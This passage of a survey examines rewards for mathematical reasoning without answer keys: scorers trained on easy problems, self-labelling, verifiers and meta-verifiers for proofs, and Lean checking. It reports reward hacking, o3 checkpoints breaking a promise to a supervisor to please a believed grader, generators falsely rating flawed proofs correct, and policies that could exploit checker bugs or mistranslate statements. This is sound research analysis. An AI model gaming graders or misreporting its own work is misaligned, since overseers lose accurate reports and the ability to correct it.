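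Burns and colleagues give two reasons the real problem may be harder. First, their large models were pretrained on text that included human-level work on these tasks, so the knowledge may have been unusually easy to draw out. This matters for mathematics because pretraining text contains many solutions to competition problems and none to unsolved ones. Second, a future model may be better at imitating its human supervisors' mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and finds that the supervisor has to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. Training for too long makes the student fit the supervisor's mistakes.

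### Scorers trained on easier problems

For mathematics, it is more realistic to assume that we have reliable answers to easy problems but not to hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this with MATH, a dataset whose problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. They trained policies and scorers on levels 1 to 3 and used only the question text from levels 4 and 5. The policies were Llemma models, open models for mathematics with 7 or 34 billion parameters. The scorers included ORMs, PRMs and a combination of the two.

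Using the scorer to select answers worked well. With 1,024 samples per problem, the 34-billion-parameter policy and a scorer trained on easy problems reached 52.5 percent on MATH-500. A majority vote over 256 samples reached at most 46.0 percent with a policy of that size fine-tuned on easy problems, and 46.4 percent with one fine-tuned on all levels. Weighting each vote by the solution's score gave the best results, and its advantage over a plain vote was larger on the harder problems. Best-of-$N$ did only about as well as the plain vote, and Sun and colleagues suspect that it over-optimised the scorer.

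Training against the scorer worked less well than the headline figure suggests. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems that 7-billion-parameter policies solved with one answer per problem. The scorer is a PRM trained on levels 1 to 3.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy problems | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Then PPO on easy problems with the answer key | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
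| Then PPO on all problems with the scorer | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Then repeated DPO on easy problems with the scorer | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Then repeated DPO on all problems with the scorer | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |
| Fine-tuning on all levels, for comparison | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |

The runs with the scorer also used the answer key on the easy problems. Sun and colleagues emphasise that 34.0 percent beats both fine-tuning on all levels and the previous best reinforcement learning result with supervision on all levels, 33.0 percent. But 23 of the 26 additional problems that PPO with the scorer solved were easy ones. The policy solved 39 of the 262 hard problems before training and 42 after. With DPO, adding the unlabelled hard problems reduced the number of hard problems solved from 42 to 28. The scorer evidently helped to choose among solutions to hard problems, but these runs give little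 evidence that it can teach a policy to solve them.

The comparison with full supervision is also hard to interpret because the model fine-tuned on all levels solved only 36 of the hard problems, fewer than the model fine-tuned on the easy ones. The share of the gap recovered has no meaning when full supervision does worse than training on easy problems, and Sun and colleagues chose not to report it because this sometimes happened.

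The researchers also used some answers to hard problems for validation. They picked the best checkpoint of each reinforcement learning run by its accuracy on a validation set of 500 problems from all five levels. A developer without answers to hard problems could not do this, and would risk stopping training too late.

An ORM alone also transferred somewhat to harder problems in programming. Sun and colleagues trained one on introductory problems from APPS, a set of coding exercises with tests. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 6.0 percent of the interview-level problems with a single program, and 10.7 percent when the ORM's scores were used to choose the best of 16. At the hardest level, this selection raised the number solved from 1 to 3 of 100 problems.

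### Labels without any answers

Another approach uses no answers even for easy problems. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a set of solutions as true or false and then fine-tune the model on its own labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for the set of labels $D$ with the highest value of

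$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum is high when the model can predict each label $y_i$ from all the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as calling two different answers to one problem true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search works as follows:

1. It starts with a few examples, typically eight, and gives them random labels.
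2. It picks an example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. It resolves any contradictions this causes.
4. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on.

Like an agreement reward such as majority vote, ICM derives labels from consistency, but it measures consistency across different problems rather than among the answers to one problem.

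Wen and colleagues tested ICM on solutions to GSM8K problems, counting a solution as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right. Llama 3.1 8B judged 77.0 percent of the test solutions correctly after training on its own labels and 78.1 percent after training on gold labels. Without fine-tuning, its accuracy was about 48 percent, so ICM recovered 96 percent of the improvement that gold labels gave. Training it on labels from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, gave 75.1 percent.

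This result is striking, but it comes from grade-school arithmetic, where the model had probably seen many similar problems. ICM can only bring out a concept that the model already has. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, in which preferring coherent labels acts as regularisation with the pretrained model as the prior. It classes such methods as semi-supervised when the whole training pipeline is considered.

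Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 pairs of responses, with no human labels. They trained a second reward model on human labels of the kind Anthropic uses in production, then trained an assistant against each. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one whose reward model used no human labels was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. These scores came from a third reward model, so they don't directly measure how many answers were correct. On a set of mathematics comparisons designed to remove superficial cues, most of the reward models they tested were close to chance, while the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels was clearly better. Human labels therefore seem to add the most in mathematics, where an ORM would most need them.

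### Cues that compete with correctness

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that ordinary test sets make such methods look safer than they are. They changed the data in three ways:

- **Distracting features.** The model had to pick the correct one of two GSM8K solutions. One of the two, chosen at random, had extra punctuation, an unusual tense or the approval of a character in the prompt.
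- **Unbalanced training sets.** The share of correct solutions varied from none to all.
- **Questions without an answer.** The set mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political value statements, for which a good scorer should give intermediate scores.

All the existing methods, including those that learn from easy examples, did significantly worse on the altered data. Combining several unsupervised scorers, or mixing them with training on easy examples, helped only in some cases.

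Each change has a counterpart in hard mathematics, where nearly all attempts at a very hard problem may be wrong and a confident style may be easier for a model to detect than a subtle error. But the conclusion is broader than the tests, in which the models gave their verdicts without writing out any reasoning and the easy examples only compared the sizes of two numbers. A scorer trained on complete solutions to levels 1 to 3 of MATH has much more to learn from. The researchers also gave an advantage to the unsupervised methods that read the model's hidden states, by using the test results to decide which end of the scale meant "true".

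### Right answers without sound reasoning

A scorer that predicts final answers well approves bad reasoning more often on tasks where a wrong argument can easily end in the right answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two tasks in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. On MATH-500, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro check solutions against reference solutions and found that a solution's answer and reasoning very rarely differed in correctness. In the other task, models chose the better of two responses to a general prompt and gave their reasons. When the choice was correct, the reasons were still flawed in 26 percent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for a 7-billion-parameter judge.

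Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. Suppose a judge has sound reasons for its choice in 60 percent of pairs and flips a coin in the rest. It is right 80 percent of the time, and a quarter of its correct choices are luck. If it instead solved 60 percent of AIME problems soundly and guessed among the 1,000 possible answers on the rest, luck would account for fewer than one in a thousand of its correct answers. Self-judging and prompted judges share the weakness of pairwise choice, because a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" also has only two values.

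The pairwise figures may be too high because the researchers counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match the main points of a human critique. A model that found a different but real fault could therefore fail the test.

Mathematical answers are also easier to reach by a shortcut than the guessing argument assumes. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with rewards for correct final answers, then gave it 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. At least one attempt combined the right answer with sound reasoning on only 26.7 percent of the problems. The figure was 31.2 percentage points higher when they counted right answers alone.

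The most common flaw, in 34 of 131 cases, was a neglected condition, such as dividing by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't zero. Another 15 were errors that did not affect the result. The 21 "miracle steps" were worse. In these, the model did confused or invalid work, then wrote down the correct result with no derivation. Mang and colleagues suspect that it had often memorized the answer. When they made it answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely ones for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 percent of those with other flaws.

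Stronger models made the same kinds of error. On 32 questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 relied on faulty reasoning. The researchers had picked questions for which all of the small model's correct answers relied on faulty reasoning, so these rates are not typical.

The two studies are compatible. Wang and colleagues examined solutions to moderately difficult problems, while Mang and colleagues looked for any success in 1,024 attempts at much harder ones. If an unsound solution reaches the right answer once in 500 attempts, such solutions are rare, but the chance of at least one in 1,024 attempts is 87 percent. A correct answer can also be weaker evidence of sound reasoning when the problem is harder. Suppose 1 percent of attempts reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. If another 90 percent reach it through sound reasoning, about one correct answer in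 90 comes from unsound reasoning, but if only another 1 percent do, the share is half. A check on MATH-500 therefore provides little evidence of how reliably a correct answer to a very hard problem indicates sound reasoning.

Scoring the reasoning directly can reduce the problem. Mang and colleagues trained the policy with a reward model that grades the whole solution against a list of criteria written for each problem. Miracle steps became 71 percent less frequent, and the share of AIME problems with at least one sound solution rose to 62.6 percent. But it is unclear who could write the list for an unsolved problem. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests 29 models at judging individual steps in solutions to hard open-ended problems, where having seen the final answer during training should help little.

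### Correct solutions that people cannot read

Some of LatentSeek's solutions are an extreme case, because a human overseer can't tell whether the reasoning is sound. Li and colleagues report that under the boxed prompt, Llama-3.1-8B often began its GSM8K solutions with fragments like "thecy" and "theella". In the solution about two trains, the only reason given in the sentence that states the answer, 230 miles, is that both trains travel the same distance, which does not yield 230. Another solution opens with "total downloads of downloads" but later adds 60, 180 and 126 to get 366, which anyone can check against the problem.

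Both solutions would get the same outcome score. A reader can confirm that the method is right in the download problem, but most of the evidence for the train solution is that its answer matches the key. Without a key, there would be hardly any evidence for it.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best reasoning for a language model may be fundamentally different from human reasoning. Their examples don't establish this, because the way the search edits the opening would garble the text whether or not the garbling helped, and the model may do its useful reasoning in the readable part that follows. Either way, a search or training run that rewards only the answer does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, which is a practical problem for oversight.

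### Policies that follow their grader

Testing a scorer on known problems also assumes that the policy behaves in the same way when the scorer is the only judge. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give a reason for doubt. They wanted to know whether a model does what it believes its developers or users want, or what it believes its grader will reward. As long as these coincide, behaviour can't distinguish them, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs:

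1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task and measured how much their behaviour differed.

The models were checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish a coding job only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it broke the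 promise 9 percent of the time. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40 and 24 percent.

Tests on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, gave similar results. The grader's influence grew over the run on average across 14 coding evaluations, while behaviour in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed little. In a separate experiment, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on unit tests followed the grader far more than the original did. Its behaviour changed by 86 percentage points on average depending on which style it believed the grader preferred, compared with 33 for the original.

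None of these tasks was mathematical, and the evidence for growth during training comes from a single run. The method also requires the model to learn the invented beliefs, which it did not always recall in more complex tasks. Most reward hacking in mathematics has a simpler explanation. Training reinforces whatever has scored well, so a policy can learn to answer 0 to every problem without representing the grader at all.

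This therefore bears only indirectly on mathematical scorers, but it does concern the step from known to unknown answers. With an answer key, a policy that optimizes for a high score and one that optimizes for correctness will give the same final answers. With an ORM, their answers may differ, because a policy that has learned which solutions the ORM overrates could produce them. If the policy can also tell which problems have a key, it may answer those correctly and exploit the ORM on the rest. The ORM's accuracy on problems with a key would then overstate its accuracy on the others. One could test for this by teaching one copy of a policy that the grader checks the derivation and another that it checks only the final answer, then comparing the solutions they write.

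## What developers use when there is no answer key

Companies that train large models have to choose a reward long before anyone has compared all the options. Their technical reports describe the chosen reward and give the finished model's scores, but seldom include a second run that differs only in the reward, because such runs are expensive. A good final score is therefore evidence that a reward can work, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

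### Exact rewards in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on problems that a program could grade. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. DeepSeek used no neural outcome or step reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

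The scale of the run somewhat supports the first reason. Training lasted 10,400 steps with 512 solutions per step, so the policy had more than five million chances to find a scorer's mistakes. With exact rewards, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the same work, reports that the hacking appeared with a different kind of scorer, the reward model for helpfulness, and that performance on complex reasoning suffered. DeepSeek trained that model on 66,000 preference pairs, none of them about reasoning questions. In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek used preference rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. This is good evidence against long training with a preference model, but weaker evidence against an ORM trained on correctness labels.

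Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't extend to tasks without a reliable reward. They used human-annotated data and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning for those tasks.

### A verifier for proofs

Proofs are one such task, since many have no final answer to compare with a key. In late 2025, DeepSeek trained a neural scorer for them after all. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built it as follows:

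1. They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise solutions.
2. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0.
3. A model called the verifier learned to list a proof's faults and then predict its score. If the expert's score is $s$ and the prediction is $s'$, the reward is $1 - |s' - s|$, provided the output has the right format.

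This reward has a loophole. A verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof 0 earns full marks even if the faults it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses too, and trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings. It checks whether the listed faults are real and whether they justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating $R_{\text{meta}}$ closes most of the loophole:

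$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores were as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier both measured the quality and supplied the reward, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

### Paying the generator to admit its errors

The verifier then supplied rewards for a proof generator. When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They responded by rewarding the assessment as well as the proof:

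$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,\big[\,0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}\,\big]$$

$s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, and $s'$ is the score the generator gives its own proof. The table shows the reward when the format is correct and the meta-verifier gives full marks to any assessment whose score matches the verifier's.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
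| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof fails, the generator receives a reward of 0.24 for reporting the failure and 0 for reporting success. The second term, which rewards this honesty, also provides a training signal on problems the policy can't solve. If every proof in a group scores 0, the proof scores alone produce no GRPO advantages, but differences in the honesty term still do.

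However, the second term rewards agreement with the verifier. Suppose the verifier misses a fatal flaw in a proof, so $s = 1$. A generator that also misses the flaw can receive a total reward of 1.00, while one that reports it and scores its proof 0 receives 0.76.

DeepSeekMath-V2 combines a trained scorer with self-judging, and the two share much of their training. Each round trains the verifier first and then starts the generator from the verifier's weights. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that has learned both to write proofs and to check them. In the final competition tests, one model did both.

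### Labels from repeated verification

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. Shao and colleagues eventually automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof $n$ times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier assesses it $m$ times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm it.
3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to experts or out of the data.

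Repeating the verifier's analysis helps when each attempt has even a small chance of finding a fault. If a single analysis finds it 10 percent of the time, 64 independent analyses all miss it only 0.1 percent of the time. But if the verifier has a misconception that hides the fault every time, 64 analyses are no better than one, and the flawed proof enters the training data with a label of 1.

This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues write that its labels aligned well with expert judgements, but they give no rate of agreement. Experts had already scored proofs for the verifier, rated analyses for the meta-verifier and, in earlier rounds, labelled new proofs with the verifier's help. Their judgements took the place of the answer key used in gold-label training. The retraining that DeepSeek had avoided with R1 became central to the method.

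For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs, analysed each 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The experts judged that it solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. These are strong results for the whole system, but they don't separate the effect of the self-assessment reward from that of the verifier or the search.

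### Reports on proof rewards in 2026

The most detailed account of a later system is NVIDIA's *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a version of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra with DeepSeek's reward for proofs but left out the self-assessment term, which they present as a design choice, not the result of a comparison. During training, the reward rose together with the proof scores given by GPT-5.5, a model from another company, so there was no sign of the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. On 30 test problems, a jury of three models from other companies gave the full search 180 of 210 points with the trained model and 162 with the original. Each model also checked its own proofs in this test, so better checking may explain part of the gain.

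The competition system used three models to write proofs: the original, the one trained by reinforcement learning, and one fine-tuned on worked examples. The last two each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule and several others on 300 proofs, counting a proof as correct if the jury gave it full marks.

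| Judges | Full marks needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning model | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned model | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialists | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialists | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The strict rule accepted 25 proofs, 23 of them correct. Requiring only 14 full marks would have added about 27 correct proofs and 28 wrong ones. Rejecting so many correct proofs is tolerable in a search, because a rejected proof stays in the pool for revision and may still be submitted. In training, the same rule would withhold the reward from most correct proofs.

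Unanimity didn't remove errors that the judges shared. All three models gave one accepted proof full marks eight times out of eight, but it relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion.

The jury also missed errors. At IMO 2026 the system scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. Its own verifiers and the jury both estimated about 32, because they overscored the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. Judges from four companies made the same mistake, so adding a judge from another model family doesn't fully fix the problem. The 1.1 percent in the table may also be too low, since it counts only errors that the jury detected.

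Other developers disclose less about how well their scorers work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek no longer uses conventional reward models, which output a single number, for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the policy judges responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge and write at the same time. DeepSeek describes the scores as highly robust and says the method needs few human annotations, but it publishes no comparison with a separate scorer. The description covers hard-to-verify tasks in general, not proofs specifically.

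*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) follows DeepSeekMath-V2 more closely. It trains a verifier from the open model Intern-S2-Preview-35B, using a meta-verifier that rates each of the verifier's analyses by how well it agrees with expert judgements. A proof passes only if all eight checks accept it. On a held-out set, this pipeline outperformed GPT-5.5 as a judge.

A judge's total score can make it look more reliable than it is. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another NVIDIA report, used a model to regrade DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs on a benchmark of 60 problems, and the total was within 4 points of the human graders' score. A judge that overrates some proofs and underrates others could come equally close because its errors would partly cancel out, but it would still give many wrong rewards in training.

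*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a loop in which Google DeepMind's research system Aletheia writes a proof, checks it and corrects it. This loop is how Aletheia solves problems, and it doesn't show which rewards were used to train the underlying model.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A developer can avoid learned judges by having the policy write its proofs in Lean, the language that *JURY-RL* used to check majority answers. For a formal statement $S$ and a proof $y$, the reward is

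$$r(S, y) = \mathbb{1}[\text{Lean accepts } y \text{ as a proof of } S]$$

This needs no answer key, human label or trained scorer. It can confirm that a statement is true, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the statement is false.

The largest published example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $x^n + y^n = z^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that dozens of Claude agents had produced a complete Lean proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders for missing steps. Mathematicians already had a proof, so the project tested the agents' ability to formalise known mathematics rather than discover new results.

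The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group, helped build. It arranges formal statements in a tree, with Lean proofs linking them. Each statement is a separate goal with its own exact check, so the agents could learn whether a step had succeeded without waiting for the final theorem. The same structure could supply frequent rewards in training, although Anthropic's account is about agents working on one project, not about training a model.

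Lean can also limit the harm from an unreliable judge. For the tests that used the most compute, DeepSeek had V4 write proofs in ordinary language and discard those that failed its own checks. The remaining proofs guided an agent that wrote the Lean version. If V4 accepts a flawed proof, the agent wastes effort, but Lean still rejects the false step. The system scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam.

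### Whether the statement says what was meant

Lean's guarantee depends on its own software being correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that made Lean display a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. Anyone can use the repaired version to recheck a proof written in good faith, but a policy in training might learn to exploit such a bug before anyone noticed.

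The larger difficulty is that Lean checks the statement as written. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who declares $a$ and $b$ as natural numbers can prove that $a - b$ is never negative, which is false for ordinary subtraction. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, Lean accepts a proof of any conclusion. A policy that writes both the statement and the proof could therefore earn rewards by mistranslating hard problems into easy ones.

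Developers reduce this risk with Comparator, a program that tests whether a submission proves exactly the statement it was given, using only permitted axioms. DeepSeek required it for V4's formal results. Anthropic used it for a new result about the Riemann zeta function, and two of its mathematicians also examined the work. Comparator can detect a changed statement, but someone still has to decide whether the original statement was right. OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) identified reading the formal statements as the one step left to people.

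The difficulty of that step depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can check the final statement in a minute. The agents' definitions of more advanced concepts appear only in the proof, so they don't affect the statement's meaning.

OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, takes more interpretation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI proved that a smooth fluid initially at rest can develop a singularity in finite time, and published a Lean version. This establishes statement C, one of four alternatives in the official Millennium Prize problem. Statement C allows an outside force to act on the fluid, and this result requires one because a fluid at rest would otherwise stay at rest. Whether a fluid can develop a singularity without an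 outside force is a separate question, and a reader can't determine by checking the proof which of the two questions the theorem addresses.

Much of mathematics doesn't yet have formal statements to check. Mathlib, the main library of Lean definitions and theorems, covers algebra well but has large gaps in differential geometry and partial differential equations. Before a policy can earn a reward for proving a theorem in these areas, someone has to define the theorem's concepts in Lean, and an error in a definition changes what the theorem means. Other mathematical work, such as choosing a good definition, proposing a conjecture or explaining why a result holds, has no single statement to prove.

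Researchers often write and judge proofs in ordinary language, even when the problem has a precise statement. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems of First Proof, a test of research-level questions. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after feedback from experts, the company considered at least five of the proofs likely to be correct. Experts had found an error in another that OpenAI had been confident about, and were still reviewing several more.
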